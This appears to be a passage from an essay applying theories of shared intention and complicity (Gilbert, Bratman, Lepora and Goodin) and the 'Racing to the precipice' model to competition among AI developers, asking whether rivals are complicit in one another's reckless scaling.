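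Gold and Sugden instead define collective intentions by the reasoning that produces them. Members of a team ask "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do?" If Alder and Birch reasoned as a team about their own payoffs, they would both hold back, since they earn 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. Racing is therefore evidence that they are not reasoning as a team, unless it serves some further goal they have. American developers might, for instance, want to keep the lead over China. But companies that pursued this goal as a team would presumably pool their chips and researchers instead of competing for them.

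### Gilbert's joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert thinks that accounts like Bratman's leave out what people who intend something together owe one another. If one footballer abandons a pass play halfway through, the others have a right to complain, not just to be disappointed that they predicted wrongly. In *Shared intention and personal intentions* (2009), she requires any account of shared intention to explain this right. Her own explanation is that the parties are jointly committed. Each has openly expressed readiness to be committed together with the others, and once they are, nobody can cancel the commitment alone.

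Gilbert also holds that people can share an intention when one of them personally lacks it. In her example, two hikers have agreed to climb to the top of a hill, and one of them privately decides to go only halfway. Until he speaks up, she says, their intention is still to reach the top. On this view, a company that signed an agreement with secret reservations would still be bound by what it openly joined.

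Some philosophers find the ban on withdrawing alone too strict, since people do seem able to leave a shared activity when circumstances change. Even with a weaker version, we can test whether rivals share an intention by asking who could complain if one of them left. If Alder closed its AI business, its investors and customers might feel betrayed, but Birch would have no grievance, because companies don't owe it to their competitors to keep racing. By contrast, if a company signed the White House Accord and then refused to attend the meetings on standards, the other signatories could complain, because it had agreed with them to attend.

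### What the rivals do share

The most obvious thing AI companies have in common is a goal of the same type. This doesn't make their work a joint project, though talk of "the industry's" aims can make it look like one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two people who each have a quarter in their pocket from two people who own one quarter between them. Companies that all want to build the most capable model resemble the people with a quarter each. Common knowledge of the goal doesn't make it a shared intention. If you and I each plan to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow, and both of us know it, we still don't intend to go together.

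Rivals can also build on each other's work without sharing an intention. Ludwig imagines two cooks, one pouring and one stirring, who each take advantage of what the other happens to be doing. Each may expect their combined efforts to produce a hollandaise sauce, but they are not making it together intentionally. A developer that reads a competitor's papers and improves on its methods is in the same position, even if it foresees that the competitor will do the same.

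A rule-governed contest, in Searle's sense, would involve a shared intention. Each boxer intends that the other take part, because there is no fight without an opponent, whereas an AI developer whose competitors vanished would have the market to itself. A boxing match also has an agreed beginning and end, but Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) warn in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. The developers do obey common rules, such as patent and contract law, but so do the bakeries in a town, and that does not give them a shared intention.

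Even when competitors agree to a contest, their agreement covers only some of what happens in it. A boxer agrees to fight under the rules, so he is not a party to the cheating if his opponent hides lead in his gloves. Drivers who agree to race through a town are different, because the danger is part of what they agree to do.

The companies may also share a belief that the technology is inevitable. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, the conviction that if someone can invent a technology, sooner or later someone will. However many companies hold this belief, it does not give them a shared intention, because an intention concerns what one is going to do rather than what will happen. The belief even counts somewhat against a shared intention, because a company that holds it treats its competitors' choices as facts to plan around.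 It may help explain recklessness, though it may be a poor excuse for it.

Finally, the leaders have said that they wish everyone would slow down. Such a wish can lead to a shared intention, but it isn't one yet, because someone can sincerely wish for a general slowdown without planning to bring it about. The shared intention it might lead to would also be an intention to race less.

### "I will stop if you stop"

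Suppose Alder announces that it will stop training larger models if Birch does, and Birch announces that it will stop if Alder does. Neither has yet committed to stopping. If both continue, both have kept their word, since neither condition was met.

Whether the exchange creates a shared intention depends on what the companies mean by it. A chief executive who tells a journalist that the company would slow down if everyone did may only be reporting a preference. But Alder may say the same words to Birch as an offer, and Birch may accept. If in doing so both openly express readiness to be bound, Gilbert would find a joint commitment to stop, and either could complain if the other resumed training in secret. Bratman would also ask whether their plans for stopping mesh. If Alder means that nobody will start a larger training run, while Birch means that nobody will release a new model to the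 public, they have not settled what they would be doing together. The public exchanges of 2026 were mostly addressed to governments and the public, and left such details open.

The companies could also stop without any shared intention. In the assurance game, each company does best by holding back if the other does, so both may stop because each correctly expects the other to. Each would still be reasoning individually, as it did in the race. Their restraint would also be fragile, because a company that no longer expected the other to hold back would resume training, and it would have no obligation to the other not to.

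### Agreement in competition law

Judges have long had to decide whether rivals who behave alike have agreed to do so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Two petrol stations that face each other across a road may both keep their prices high without agreeing to, because each can see the other's prices and knows the other would match a cut within the hour. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and it is not illegal in itself.

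In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers sued the large regional telephone companies that emerged from the break-up of AT&T's monopoly, claiming that the companies had conspired to obstruct new competitors and to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the complaint had to be dismissed. Parallel conduct and a bare assertion of conspiracy were not enough without facts that made an agreement plausible. Each company had its own reasons to resist newcomers, and former monopolists might well stay in their own territories because they expected their neighbours to do the same.

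The further facts that point to an agreement are called plus factors. Courts have no definitive list, but they commonly look for a motive to conspire, evidence of communication between the companies, and above all conduct that would have harmed a company unless its rivals did the same. Several of these factors were present in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a Texas cinema business sent eight film distributors a letter demanding restrictions such as minimum ticket prices, and each copy named all eight as addressees. Any distributor that complied alone risked losing business. When they complied, the Court inferred an agreement, reasoning that each knew of the invitation to act together and accepted it.

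By this test, the companies' decisions to race look independent, but a simultaneous slowdown might not. Alder's decision to train a larger model can be explained without an agreement, because the company expects to profit from the model anyway. If every leading developer halted training in the same week, after their chief executives had publicly offered to stop if the others would, the case would look more like *Interstate Circuit*. Halting could hurt any company that did it alone, and the chief executives' offers would be a public invitation to act together. Felstead includes output restrictions in his analysis of antitrust concerns, and argues that the mere possibility of legal action may deter companies from cooperating on safety.

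The legal test is limited evidence about shared intentions. *Twombly* governs what a complaint must contain, so a failed complaint does not prove that there was no agreement. Antitrust law is also designed to catch restraints on competition, and an understanding to compete faster would hardly be one. Still, the courts' experience supports the philosophers' conclusion that mutual awareness and matching behaviour do not amount to acting together.

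### Joint bodies, investments and computing deals

Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in *Twombly*, pointed out that the telephone companies belonged to the same trade associations. He cited Adam Smith's remark that people of the same trade seldom meet without ending up in a conspiracy against the public. The majority was not persuaded. Leading AI developers also meet, and some of them do much more than meet.

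Several developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit for the safe development of advanced AI. In late 2025, Felstead listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum runs a fund for independent safety research and, since March 2025, a voluntary arrangement for sharing information among its members, though few details of the arrangement are public. OpenAI and Anthropic also cooperated directly in 2025, when they ran their own safety evaluations on each other's models and published the results. Each company did its tests as part of an exchange it had arranged with the other, so Bratman, Gilbert and Searle could all recognise a shared intention here.

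Agreements with a third party are weaker evidence of a shared intention. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to give the US government early versions of their models for evaluation before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Companies can each make the same agreement with a government without agreeing on anything among themselves. The White House Accord goes further because its signatories also made commitments to one another, though not about how fast they train.

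The strongest evidence against the assumption comes from the companies' investments and computing deals. Google, which builds its own models, also invests in Anthropic and is one of its main suppliers. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would expand its use of Google's specialised AI chips to up to one million, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. A month later Microsoft, long OpenAI's most important backer, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft.

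These contracts concern scaling itself. Google and Anthropic intend that Anthropic will run its models on Google's chips, and their plans for delivery, power and payment have to fit together. If one side withdrew without cause, the other could sue. So leading developers do sometimes share an intention that one of them should scale up. They may do so in pairs, as supplier and customer or as investor and recipient, while competing for users.

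Such a pair does not jointly intend the whole race, and usually does not jointly intend any reckless decision within it. The contract settles how many chips arrive and when, while the customer decides how long to test the model it trains on them. But if the supplier insisted on a schedule that left no time for testing, the lack of testing would be part of their common plan. Deals between pairs also do not create an intention shared by all the competitors. If Alder rents computing power from Birch, their contract gives neither of them a shared intention with Cedar, and it does not make Birch's decision about its own next model a joint one.

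### From shared safety work to scaling

Developers who exchange accident reports share an intention about the reports and nothing else, so their cooperation on safety is no evidence that they are scaling their models as a joint effort. Similarly, two farmers who maintain a flood bank together are not also deciding together how each will drain his own fields.

A broader shared intention would affect scaling. If Alder and Birch intended together to keep the risk from their models below some limit, on Bratman's account each would have to fit its other plans, including its training plans, to that intention. A reckless training run by Birch would conflict with the shared intention, and Birch would have let Alder down without making Alder a participant in the run. Felstead's possible forms of collaboration include such an agreement, under which developers would pause if a model crossed certain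 safety thresholds.

Safety work can also be part of a joint plan to go faster. Suppose Alder and Birch agree to test each other's models so that both can cut their own testing from twelve weeks to five and release sooner. Both companies then intend the shorter schedules, because those are the purpose of the exchange. If the plan is reckless, they commit a joint wrong, each as a principal.

Without such a plan, cooperation on safety mainly affects what each company knows. If Alder tests Birch's model and finds a dangerous fault, and Birch later releases the model anyway, Alder has not joined in that decision. But Alder can no longer claim that it didn't know about the fault.

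## Lepora and Goodin's account: knowingly contributing to another's wrong

Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* that a person who knowingly contributes to someone else's wrong is complicit in it, even without joining in or wanting it to succeed. On this account, rival AI developers who share no intention to scale recklessly may still be complicit in one another's wrongs, because they can affect one another's decisions.

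Lepora is a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and Goodin is a philosopher. Their book opens with a young soldier in a war-torn country asking Lepora whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, because condoms would at least protect the victims from infection and unwanted pregnancy, and then wondered whether her answer had made her complicit. She would hardly have had reason to wonder if complicity required a shared aim. Lepora and Goodin wanted an account on which people who hate a wrong can still be morally responsible for contributing to it.

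They distinguish participating in what others do from contributing to it. A participant joins the group and does part of the work towards a shared end, while a contributor helps from outside. A householder who gives money to a Boy Scout collecting for his troop's project contributes to the project without joining the troop. Similarly, the United States can contribute to Britain's war against Germany by lending it ships, without entering the war as an ally under a joint command. The Scouts' project is harmless, so the householder is not complicit. But if he knew that the troop was collecting for petrol to burn down a rival troop's hut, the fact that he was not a Scout would hardly excuse him.

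Lepora and Goodin complain that Kutz blurs this distinction, which is a little unfair, since Kutz discusses facilitators such as the gun merchant separately. Part of the disagreement is about words. Lepora and Goodin reserve "complicity" for people who help from outside. They hold that the Dresden airmen's acts together constituted the firebombing, which makes the airmen co-principals on their terms. The substantive disagreement is over what the outsider is responsible for. Kutz would hold a gun merchant accountable for his indifference and for his part in how the trade does business. On Lepora and Goodin's account, a merchant who knows what the buyer plans is complicit in the shooting itself.

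### The three minimum conditions

A secondary agent is complicit only if all of these are true:

1. The agent makes a contribution to the principal's act that is neither involuntary nor accidental.
2. The agent knows that this contributes to the principal's act, or is culpably ignorant of it.
3. The agent knows that the principal's act is wrong, or is culpably ignorant of it.

Ignorance is culpable when the agent could and should have known better, meaning that they had a way to find out and that doing so was worth the time and effort.

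Lepora and Goodin require that a contributor intend the contributing act, but not the wrong it contributes to. A donor who signs a cheque, knowing that the recipient will spend the money on weapons and kill people with them, meets this condition by intending to sign the cheque. Their opponents think the donor is to blame only if he or she also intends the killings to succeed. Criminal lawyers have long disagreed about whether knowledge without purpose is enough, but Lepora and Goodin are proposing a moral standard, which they deliberately set low.

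Lepora and Goodin defend their account with three versions of a story. A wife asks a doctor to prescribe a drug, which she secretly gives her husband so that he will sleep while she meets her lover. In the first version, the doctor is the lover and shares her purpose. In the second, the doctor wants to do research on the drug, so they agree on the means but not the end. In the third, the doctor only wants the large fee she offers, and would be delighted if she lost the prescription on the way home and had to pay for another. Lepora and Goodin judge the doctor complicit in all three versions.

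The third version resembles the case of business rivals, because the doctor would be happy for the wife's plan to go wrong. However, the doctor earns the fee by helping the wife, whereas Alder earns nothing by hurrying Birch.

A person who meets the conditions has "a case to answer", but may be able to answer it well. Complicity is a pro tanto wrong, which means that it counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. Oskar Schindler's factory supplied the German war effort, which made him complicit in it, but running the factory also let him save more than 1,200 Jewish workers from deportation and death. Lepora and Goodin think it is more honest to say that such a person did wrong for the sake of a greater good than to say that, because of good intentions, the person did no wrong.

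### From joint wrongdoing to mere association

People use "complicity" for many kinds of involvement, and Lepora and Goodin sort these by how the agent relates to the wrong and to the plan behind it. The table uses a bank robbery to illustrate them.

| Kind | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full joint wrongdoing | Shares the plan and does the same thing as the other principals | Two robbers who both point guns at the staff |
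| Co-operation | Shares the plan and does a different part of it | The gang's lookout |
| Conspiracy | Shares in making the plan | A planner who drops out before the robbery |
| Collusion | Joins in the plan secretly | A guard who arranges to leave a door open |
| Complicity simpliciter ("without qualification") | Knowingly contributes in a way that the other terms don't cover | A shopkeeper who sells the gang a precision drill, knowing what it is for |
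| Collaboration | Follows a plan that others have made, perhaps unwillingly | A teller who opens the vault at gunpoint |
| Connivance | Ignores the wrong or tacitly permits it | A witness who looks away |
| Condoning | Pardons the wrong | A customer who forgives the robbers |
| Consorting | Keeps company with the wrongdoers | A friend who dines with the gang |
| Contiguity | Stays physically close to the wrongdoers | A lodger in the gang's house |

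The gunmen, the lookout and the guard are all principals. The planner who drops out is a principal in the conspiracy but only a contributor to the robbery. The shopkeeper and the teller are also contributors, although the teller is not to blame, having acted under threat. Connivance, condoning, consorting and contiguity amount to complicity only when they help to cause a wrong. If robbers get bolder because witnesses keep looking away, the witnesses' connivance contributes to the next robbery.

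Lepora and Goodin also apply the classification to organisations. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, leaders of the defeated army and its militias controlled refugee camps in neighbouring countries and used the refugees as human shields. The government of Zaire let them bring heavy weapons across the border, which made it a collaborator. A nurse who told an interviewer "I close my eyes and I treat people" was conniving. The aid agencies could not say the same, because they knew that the militias would divert some of the food and equipment. Lepora and Goodin class them as complicit simpliciter, although the agencies deplored what the militias were doing and may have been right to stay.

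The requirement of a causal contribution is controversial, and Lepora had earlier done without it. In *The Tortured Patient*, Lepora and Millum (2011) treat complicity as having two dimensions, assistance and shared intention, either of which can be enough. In their view, someone who joins a neo-Nazi party can be complicit in the violence it incites without doing anything to help, because joining signals agreement with the party's goals. By the 2013 book's standard, this person is complicit only if joining could help bring about the violence, for instance by encouraging it.

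Donohue (2021), in *A Deliberative Conception of Moral Complicity*, argues that complicity requires neither contribution nor intentional participation. In her example, Agatha tells her roommate Brianna how she plans to cheat in an exam. Brianna hopes she won't do it, but nods along and doesn't object. Agatha would have cheated whatever Brianna said, but Donohue thinks Brianna is still complicit because she failed in her duty to talk the matter through honestly. If this is right, a developer that keeps quiet about a competitor's shortcuts might be complicit through silence alone. But while roommates who discuss each other's plans plausibly owe each other candour, it is much less clear that competing companies do. Donohue offers her view as one sufficient ground of complicity among others, so Lepora and Goodin's conditions could still be enough to make Alder complicit.

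### The blameworthiness formula

Once a person has met the minimum conditions, how much blame attaches to the contribution depends on four things, according to Lepora and Goodin:

- the badness of the principal wrong;
- the secondary agent's responsibility for the contributory act;
- the extent of the contribution;
- the extent to which the secondary agent shares the principal's purpose.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, combines the factors in an equation. With B for badness, R for responsibility, C for contribution and S for shared purpose, it is:

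pro tanto blameworthiness = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

Responsibility (R) depends on whether the agent acted voluntarily and whether they knew, or could and should have known, that they were contributing and that the principal's act was wrong. If any of these elements is missing altogether, R is zero. Since R is a factor in both products, the blame is then zero too, which is why the teller at gunpoint bears none.

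The first factor is the badness of the wrong, which may not match the blameworthiness of the person who commits it. Suppose Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim has done the worse thing, but he acted under duress, so Sam is more to blame. Birch might similarly plead that competition left it little choice. Even if this partly excused Birch, it would not make its decision any less bad, and so would not lower Alder's share of the blame.

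When shared purpose is zero, the second product is also zero and only R × B × C remains. An agent who shares none of the principal's purposes can therefore still be blameworthy, and highly so if the wrong is bad enough. Suppose we could score badness in points and contribution as a percentage. With full responsibility and no shared purpose, an agent who contributed 2% to a wrong of 1,000 points would score 20, while an agent who contributed 50% to a wrong of 30 points would score 15. Brock (2016), in *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation*, cites Lepora and Goodin's example of a postman who simply delivered mail for the Nazis. His contribution was tiny, but his blameworthiness might still be quite high because the Holocaust was so great a wrong.

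Someone who does not share the wrongdoer's purpose, however, is to blame only if they contribute to the wrong. Alder is Birch's rival and does not want it to succeed, so a critic cannot make up for weak evidence of a contribution by pointing to Alder's sympathies, as one might with an admirer of the gang.

A shared purpose may be rare when the wrong is recklessness. When the developer Birch cuts its testing to release sooner, it doesn't aim to endanger anyone. An investor who presses Birch to hurry shares its purpose of releasing sooner, but a competitor doesn't.

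Another flaw in the equation is that its second product leaves out badness, so fully sharing a shoplifter's purpose would add as much blame as fully sharing a murderer's. The equation gives sensible results only if the measure of shared purpose already reflects how bad the purpose is.

### Measuring the extent of a contribution

Lepora and Goodin describe the contribution factor as roughly the percentage of the wrong's badness that might be causally attributable to the agent's act. They build it from several scales.

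The first is how essential the act is. A contribution is definitely essential if every realistic way the wrong could happen requires it, and potentially essential if only some of them do. A back-up assassin is potentially essential, because the first assassin's gun might jam. In the Rwandan case, Lepora and Goodin say the decision to set up camps without separating fighters from civilians was definitely essential to the later abuse. An agency that supplied food and water was at most potentially essential, and only if the militias diverted its supplies and might have needed them to succeed.

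Centrality quantifies this as the share of the ways the wrong might happen, weighted by probability, in which the contribution is necessary. Suppose a gang might open a safe with a drill (probability 0.5), by bribing an employee (0.3) or with explosives (0.2). Someone whose help is necessary only for the drilling has a centrality of 0.5, while someone whose help is necessary for all three methods has a centrality of 1. Lepora and Goodin say that centrality also depends on the size of the contribution.

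Proximity is the act's place in the chain of causes. The more choices and accidents must still occur before the wrong does, the less certain the act is to lead to it, and the less responsible the contributor is. An early act can still carry heavy responsibility if it is irreversible and locks in the steps that follow. A contribution may even come after a wrong if the wrong is part of a continuing practice, as when forgiving one abuse helps to sustain later ones.

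The last two scales concern the plan. Some contributors help to make it, while others take it as given. One scientist might help to plan a nuclear bomb while another is paid to do a technical job to someone else's specification. Both are complicit, but in different roles. Contributors also differ in how closely they follow what the principal is doing and adjust their own acts to make the principal's plan work. Competitors watch one another closely, but they don't adjust their acts to make one another's plans work.

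Lepora and Goodin think that morality should guide people's choices, so they base all these judgements on what the agent could and should have expected when acting, whether or not the wrong occurred. Taken literally, this would make Alder just as blameworthy if Birch had unexpectedly kept to its twelve weeks of testing. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that complicity is involvement in a wrong someone else commits. It would be better to say that, in that case, Alder had risked complicity and could be criticised for doing so.

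### Is the threshold too low?

In his review, Hugo Slim (2013) praises the book but calls its framework "a bit clunky". He describes the threshold for complicity as very minimalist, and predicts that some readers will find the approach too liberal or too consequentialist, because it lets good results justify dealings with wrongdoers. He also sees the point of a low threshold, because people who recognise early that they have a case to answer are less likely to slide into something worse. Philippe Calain (2017), in *Response to 'On Complicity and Compromise'*, notes that the strict definition requires only causality and knowledge. Lepora and Goodin leave out shared purpose, which he judges they do "perhaps controversially but in any case convincingly".

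Brock's article shows how far the account reaches. She argues that consumers in rich countries are often culpably complicit when they buy goods from sweatshops, although no single purchase is essential to the exploitation and the buyers would rather have no part in it. Readers who find this absurd will think the threshold for complicity is too low. It is less absurd if "complicit" means only that a shopper has something to justify, but many people take the word to mean that the shopper has done wrong.

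French (2016), in *Complicity*, worries about using complicity to hold one agent accountable for what another does. Lepora and Goodin's formula partly answers this worry because it measures blame for the contributor's own act. But that blame still depends partly on how bad the other agent's act is.

Shue (2017), in *Complicity and torture*, accepts that it can be right to contribute to a wrong without sharing its purpose, if one can reasonably expect to lessen the victims' suffering. He doubts that this justifies doctors who treat victims of the psychological torture developed by the CIA. Such torture aims to make prisoners compliant, so a doctor could not assume that a prisoner's stated wishes were his own. The authorities would not let any one doctor get to know the prisoner, and they control the situation so completely that a doctor could not act independently even if she knew what was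 good for him.

Lepora and Goodin (2016) grant in reply that such a prisoner may be unable to decide for himself, but argue that rejecting his request for treatment for that reason would abandon him and victimise him further. Refusing might even reinforce the torturers' message that he is a helpless child, which would make the refusal itself complicit. Their answer is strongest against Shue's first point. But if the doctor has no freedom of action, as Shue also says, it is hard to see how she could expect to lessen the harm. The dispute is about when complicity is justified, and Shue does not challenge the three minimum conditions.

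### Applying the conditions to Alder

Alder released its model voluntarily. Its managers were under commercial pressure, but that is a weak excuse. Lepora and Millum would excuse a doctor who helps torturers under a credible threat of death, but they warn against extending the excuse to every kind of pressure, and losing customers is much less serious than losing one's life. Alder's managers also expected the effect on Birch, so it was not accidental.

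It is harder to say whether the release was a contribution. In a passage Brock quotes, Lepora and Goodin include acts that induce or incentivise a wrong, as when a thief steals a painting only because a dealer is ready to sell it. Brock compares shoppers to the dealer, because manufacturers would not run sweatshops if nobody bought the goods. Both the dealer and the shoppers reward the wrong, but Alder offers Birch no reward. It makes careful testing more costly for Birch by threatening to take its customers. Lepora and Goodin do count some unwelcome pressure as a contribution, such as Sam's threat to Jim's wife. But unlike Sam, who demanded the killing, Alder demanded nothing of Birch, which could have lowered its prices or accepted second place for a few months.

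According to the same passage, someone who is complicit simpliciter knows, or should have known, that the act will "advance whatever intentions the principal has". Birch intends to win, and Alder's release makes winning harder. A critic could reply that the release led Birch to form a new intention to cut its testing, and that prompting a reckless intention can be as serious as helping someone carry out an existing one. This is plausible, but it stretches the definition. The critic's case is simpler if Alder's work also helps Birch build its model, for example by showing it which methods succeed.

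Cedar is easier to judge because it entered the market too late to contribute to Birch's decision. It therefore fails the first condition, although it met Lawson's modified principle. Cedar may still contribute to Birch's next decision.

Alder clearly meets the second condition, because it knew that its release would probably make Birch hurry. It did not know that Birch would choose five weeks rather than six, but Lepora and Goodin do not require a contributor to know much about the details of the principal's plan.

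The third condition is easier to dispute, because Alder had to judge a decision that Birch had not yet made. In most of Lepora and Goodin's examples, the wrongdoer already has a plan and the contributor knows what it is. Alder could foresee that Birch would rush, but whether rushing would be reckless depended on what Birch's model could do and whether other safeguards could replace the missing seven weeks of testing. Much of this was confidential, and Alder is not at fault for not knowing what it had no way to find out.

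But Alder builds such models itself, and can judge better than almost anyone outside Birch how much testing they need. If Alder spent twelve weeks testing a comparable model, it could not easily claim that it thought five weeks were enough. If Alder also tests for only five weeks and considers that safe, it may sincerely believe that Birch is doing nothing wrong. Whether that belief excuses Alder depends on whether it had good grounds for its own standard.

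## How one developer's work contributes to a rival's scaling

Alder is complicit in Birch's decision only if something Alder did contributed to it. Alder's work could contribute in four ways. It can supply means, such as methods or finished models that Birch builds on. It can supply reasons, by showing that a technique works or that customers will pay for it. It can apply pressure, by making Birch afraid of falling behind. And it can lower the standard by which Birch's managers, or the public, judge whether Birch is being careful enough. Amodei's remark that "being ahead also accelerates the field" could describe any of these, but some fit the idea of contributing to a wrong better than others.

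### Supplying means

AI developers have long built on one another's published methods. In 2017 researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, a neural network design. OpenAI built its first GPT model on that design the following year, and most leading language models since then have used some version of it. Askell and colleagues count free-riding on the leader's research and development among the advantages of entering a market late. Without other developers' research, Cedar could hardly have entered the market so quickly.

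A developer may publish a method to make its rivals safer. Amodei's strategy relies on other companies adopting the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. But a safety technique can also improve a product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers they prefer. The method owes much to research on making AI do what people want, and it also helped turn language models into chatbots that millions of people use. A developer that publishes such a method can foresee that it will help rivals grow as well as become safer.

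Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are a more complete form of help, because whoever has them has the finished model. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1, along with several smaller models it had made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers. Meta and Alibaba had made the weights of Llama and Qwen public and could not take them back.

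Researchers who move to a rival developer take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which approaches have already failed, and this can save the new employer a lot of time. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports on Jacob Coxon, who spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He worked at OpenAI and then, in 2026, at Anthropic, before leaving the industry in September.

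But the old employer rarely makes this contribution willingly. Lepora and Goodin exclude involuntary contributions, so Alder is not complicit in what Birch does with an engineer it hired away or with weights its agents stole. The exclusion would not apply if Alder lent Birch the engineer.

### Supplying reasons

A developer can speed up a rival by showing that an idea works, even without sharing the method. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept the details of its training secret. About four months later DeepSeek published R1, which performed about as well on many reasoning tests, along with a description of how it had trained the model. DeepSeek still had to find a method, but o1 had shown that it was possible. A manager can commit a large computing budget to an uncertain idea more confidently once a competitor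 has made it work.

Evidence that AI pays has a similar effect, and it also reaches investors and newcomers. Cedar entered the market because it saw what Alder and Birch were earning. Among real companies, OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot about ten weeks later. Google had reason to act because ChatGPT showed how many people wanted such a product. Google also had reason to fear ChatGPT as a competitor, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

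### Applying pressure

A developer can give a rival a reason to race by making racing more attractive, or put pressure on it by increasing what it would lose by holding back. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reports that in September 2026, a week after Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown, three sources told Reuters that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

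凤凰网's *消息称Anthropic拟于IPO前推出新AI模型，应对GPT-6 Astra竞争压力* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the same Reuters report, reports that Astra accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by the expenses platform Ramp, against about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable, and that some investors were reassessing Anthropic's position. According to one source, Anthropic was still evaluating the new model's safety while it discussed whether to release it. Anthropic declined to comment. If the sources were right, a rival's success was influencing the timing of a release, but nothing in their account suggests that Anthropic skipped a safety test because of it.

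Many experts regard competition as one of the most serious risks in AI. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, over three rounds in which they could read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Competitive dynamics, which covered races between states as well as between developers, scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest score. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years if organisations carried on as before. Saeri and colleagues caution that such figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

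Recent evidence also suggests that a company can withstand the pressure. On 30 November 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will also try waiting 14 days before using it in research to improve later models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that slowing down has a competitive cost. Yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. A delay of some weeks by a company near the front is a mild test, but it makes it harder for Birch to claim that it had no choice.

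### *Racing to the precipice*

The best-known formal model of this pressure is in *Racing to the precipice* (2016), where Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. A team's speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. If the winner chose safety *s*, the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

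A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins safely, and when *e* is 1, it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose Birch has a capability of 0.9, Alder has 0.6, enmity is 0.5, and both companies know these values. How careful can Birch be without losing its lead?

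- If Birch chooses safety 0.6 and wins, Alder's expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. To overtake Birch, Alder would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, and its expected payoff would then be just under 0.3. Alder has nothing to gain, so it lets Birch win.
- If Birch chooses safety 0.7, Alder gets 0.35 by losing. It could now overtake Birch with a safety level just under 0.4, which would be worth nearly 0.4. Alder overtakes.

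Birch can therefore raise its safety level only to 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Now suppose that Alder raises its capability from 0.6 to 0.8. Birch's lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, the level of safety it can maintain falls to 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles to 80%. Alder has not helped Birch and wants it to lose, yet Alder's progress has made Birch's model far more dangerous.

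Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can increase when there are more teams, when there is more enmity between them, and, to their surprise, when they have more information about one another's capabilities. Teams with this information know exactly how much safety they can give up, and a product launch gives it to a developer's rivals.

The model is outdated in an important way, because today's developers release one AI system after another, and a company in third place can still release a dangerous one. In the model, the race ends when one team wins, and only the winner's AI can do harm, so a team that has fallen far behind endangers nobody.

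### Does racing make opponents race?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) criticises the view that a government, usually the US government, should hurry to build artificial general intelligence before its competitors do. People who hold this view tend to assume that the opponent will race in any case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a government can influence whether its opponent races, and that by racing it makes the opponent more likely to race too.

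Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma. An actor gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both race and 0 if only the opponent races. The usual argument for racing treats the opponent's choice as fixed. But if my racing raises the chance that my opponent races from 20% to 90%, my expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 from racing and 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4 from holding back. I made up these probabilities only to illustrate the argument, and they warn against giving weight to anything in their payoffs except the order.

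Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the argument to the United States and China in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American race might provoke the competition it was supposed to win.

This argument is about states, which fear military domination and may go to war, but it also applies to developers, which mostly fear losing customers, investors and staff. It requires only that one side's choice affects the other's. The argument undermines a common excuse. Coxon said of Anthropic that "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". A company that reasons this way should consider how far its own speed has made its rivals less careful.

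### A laboratory race

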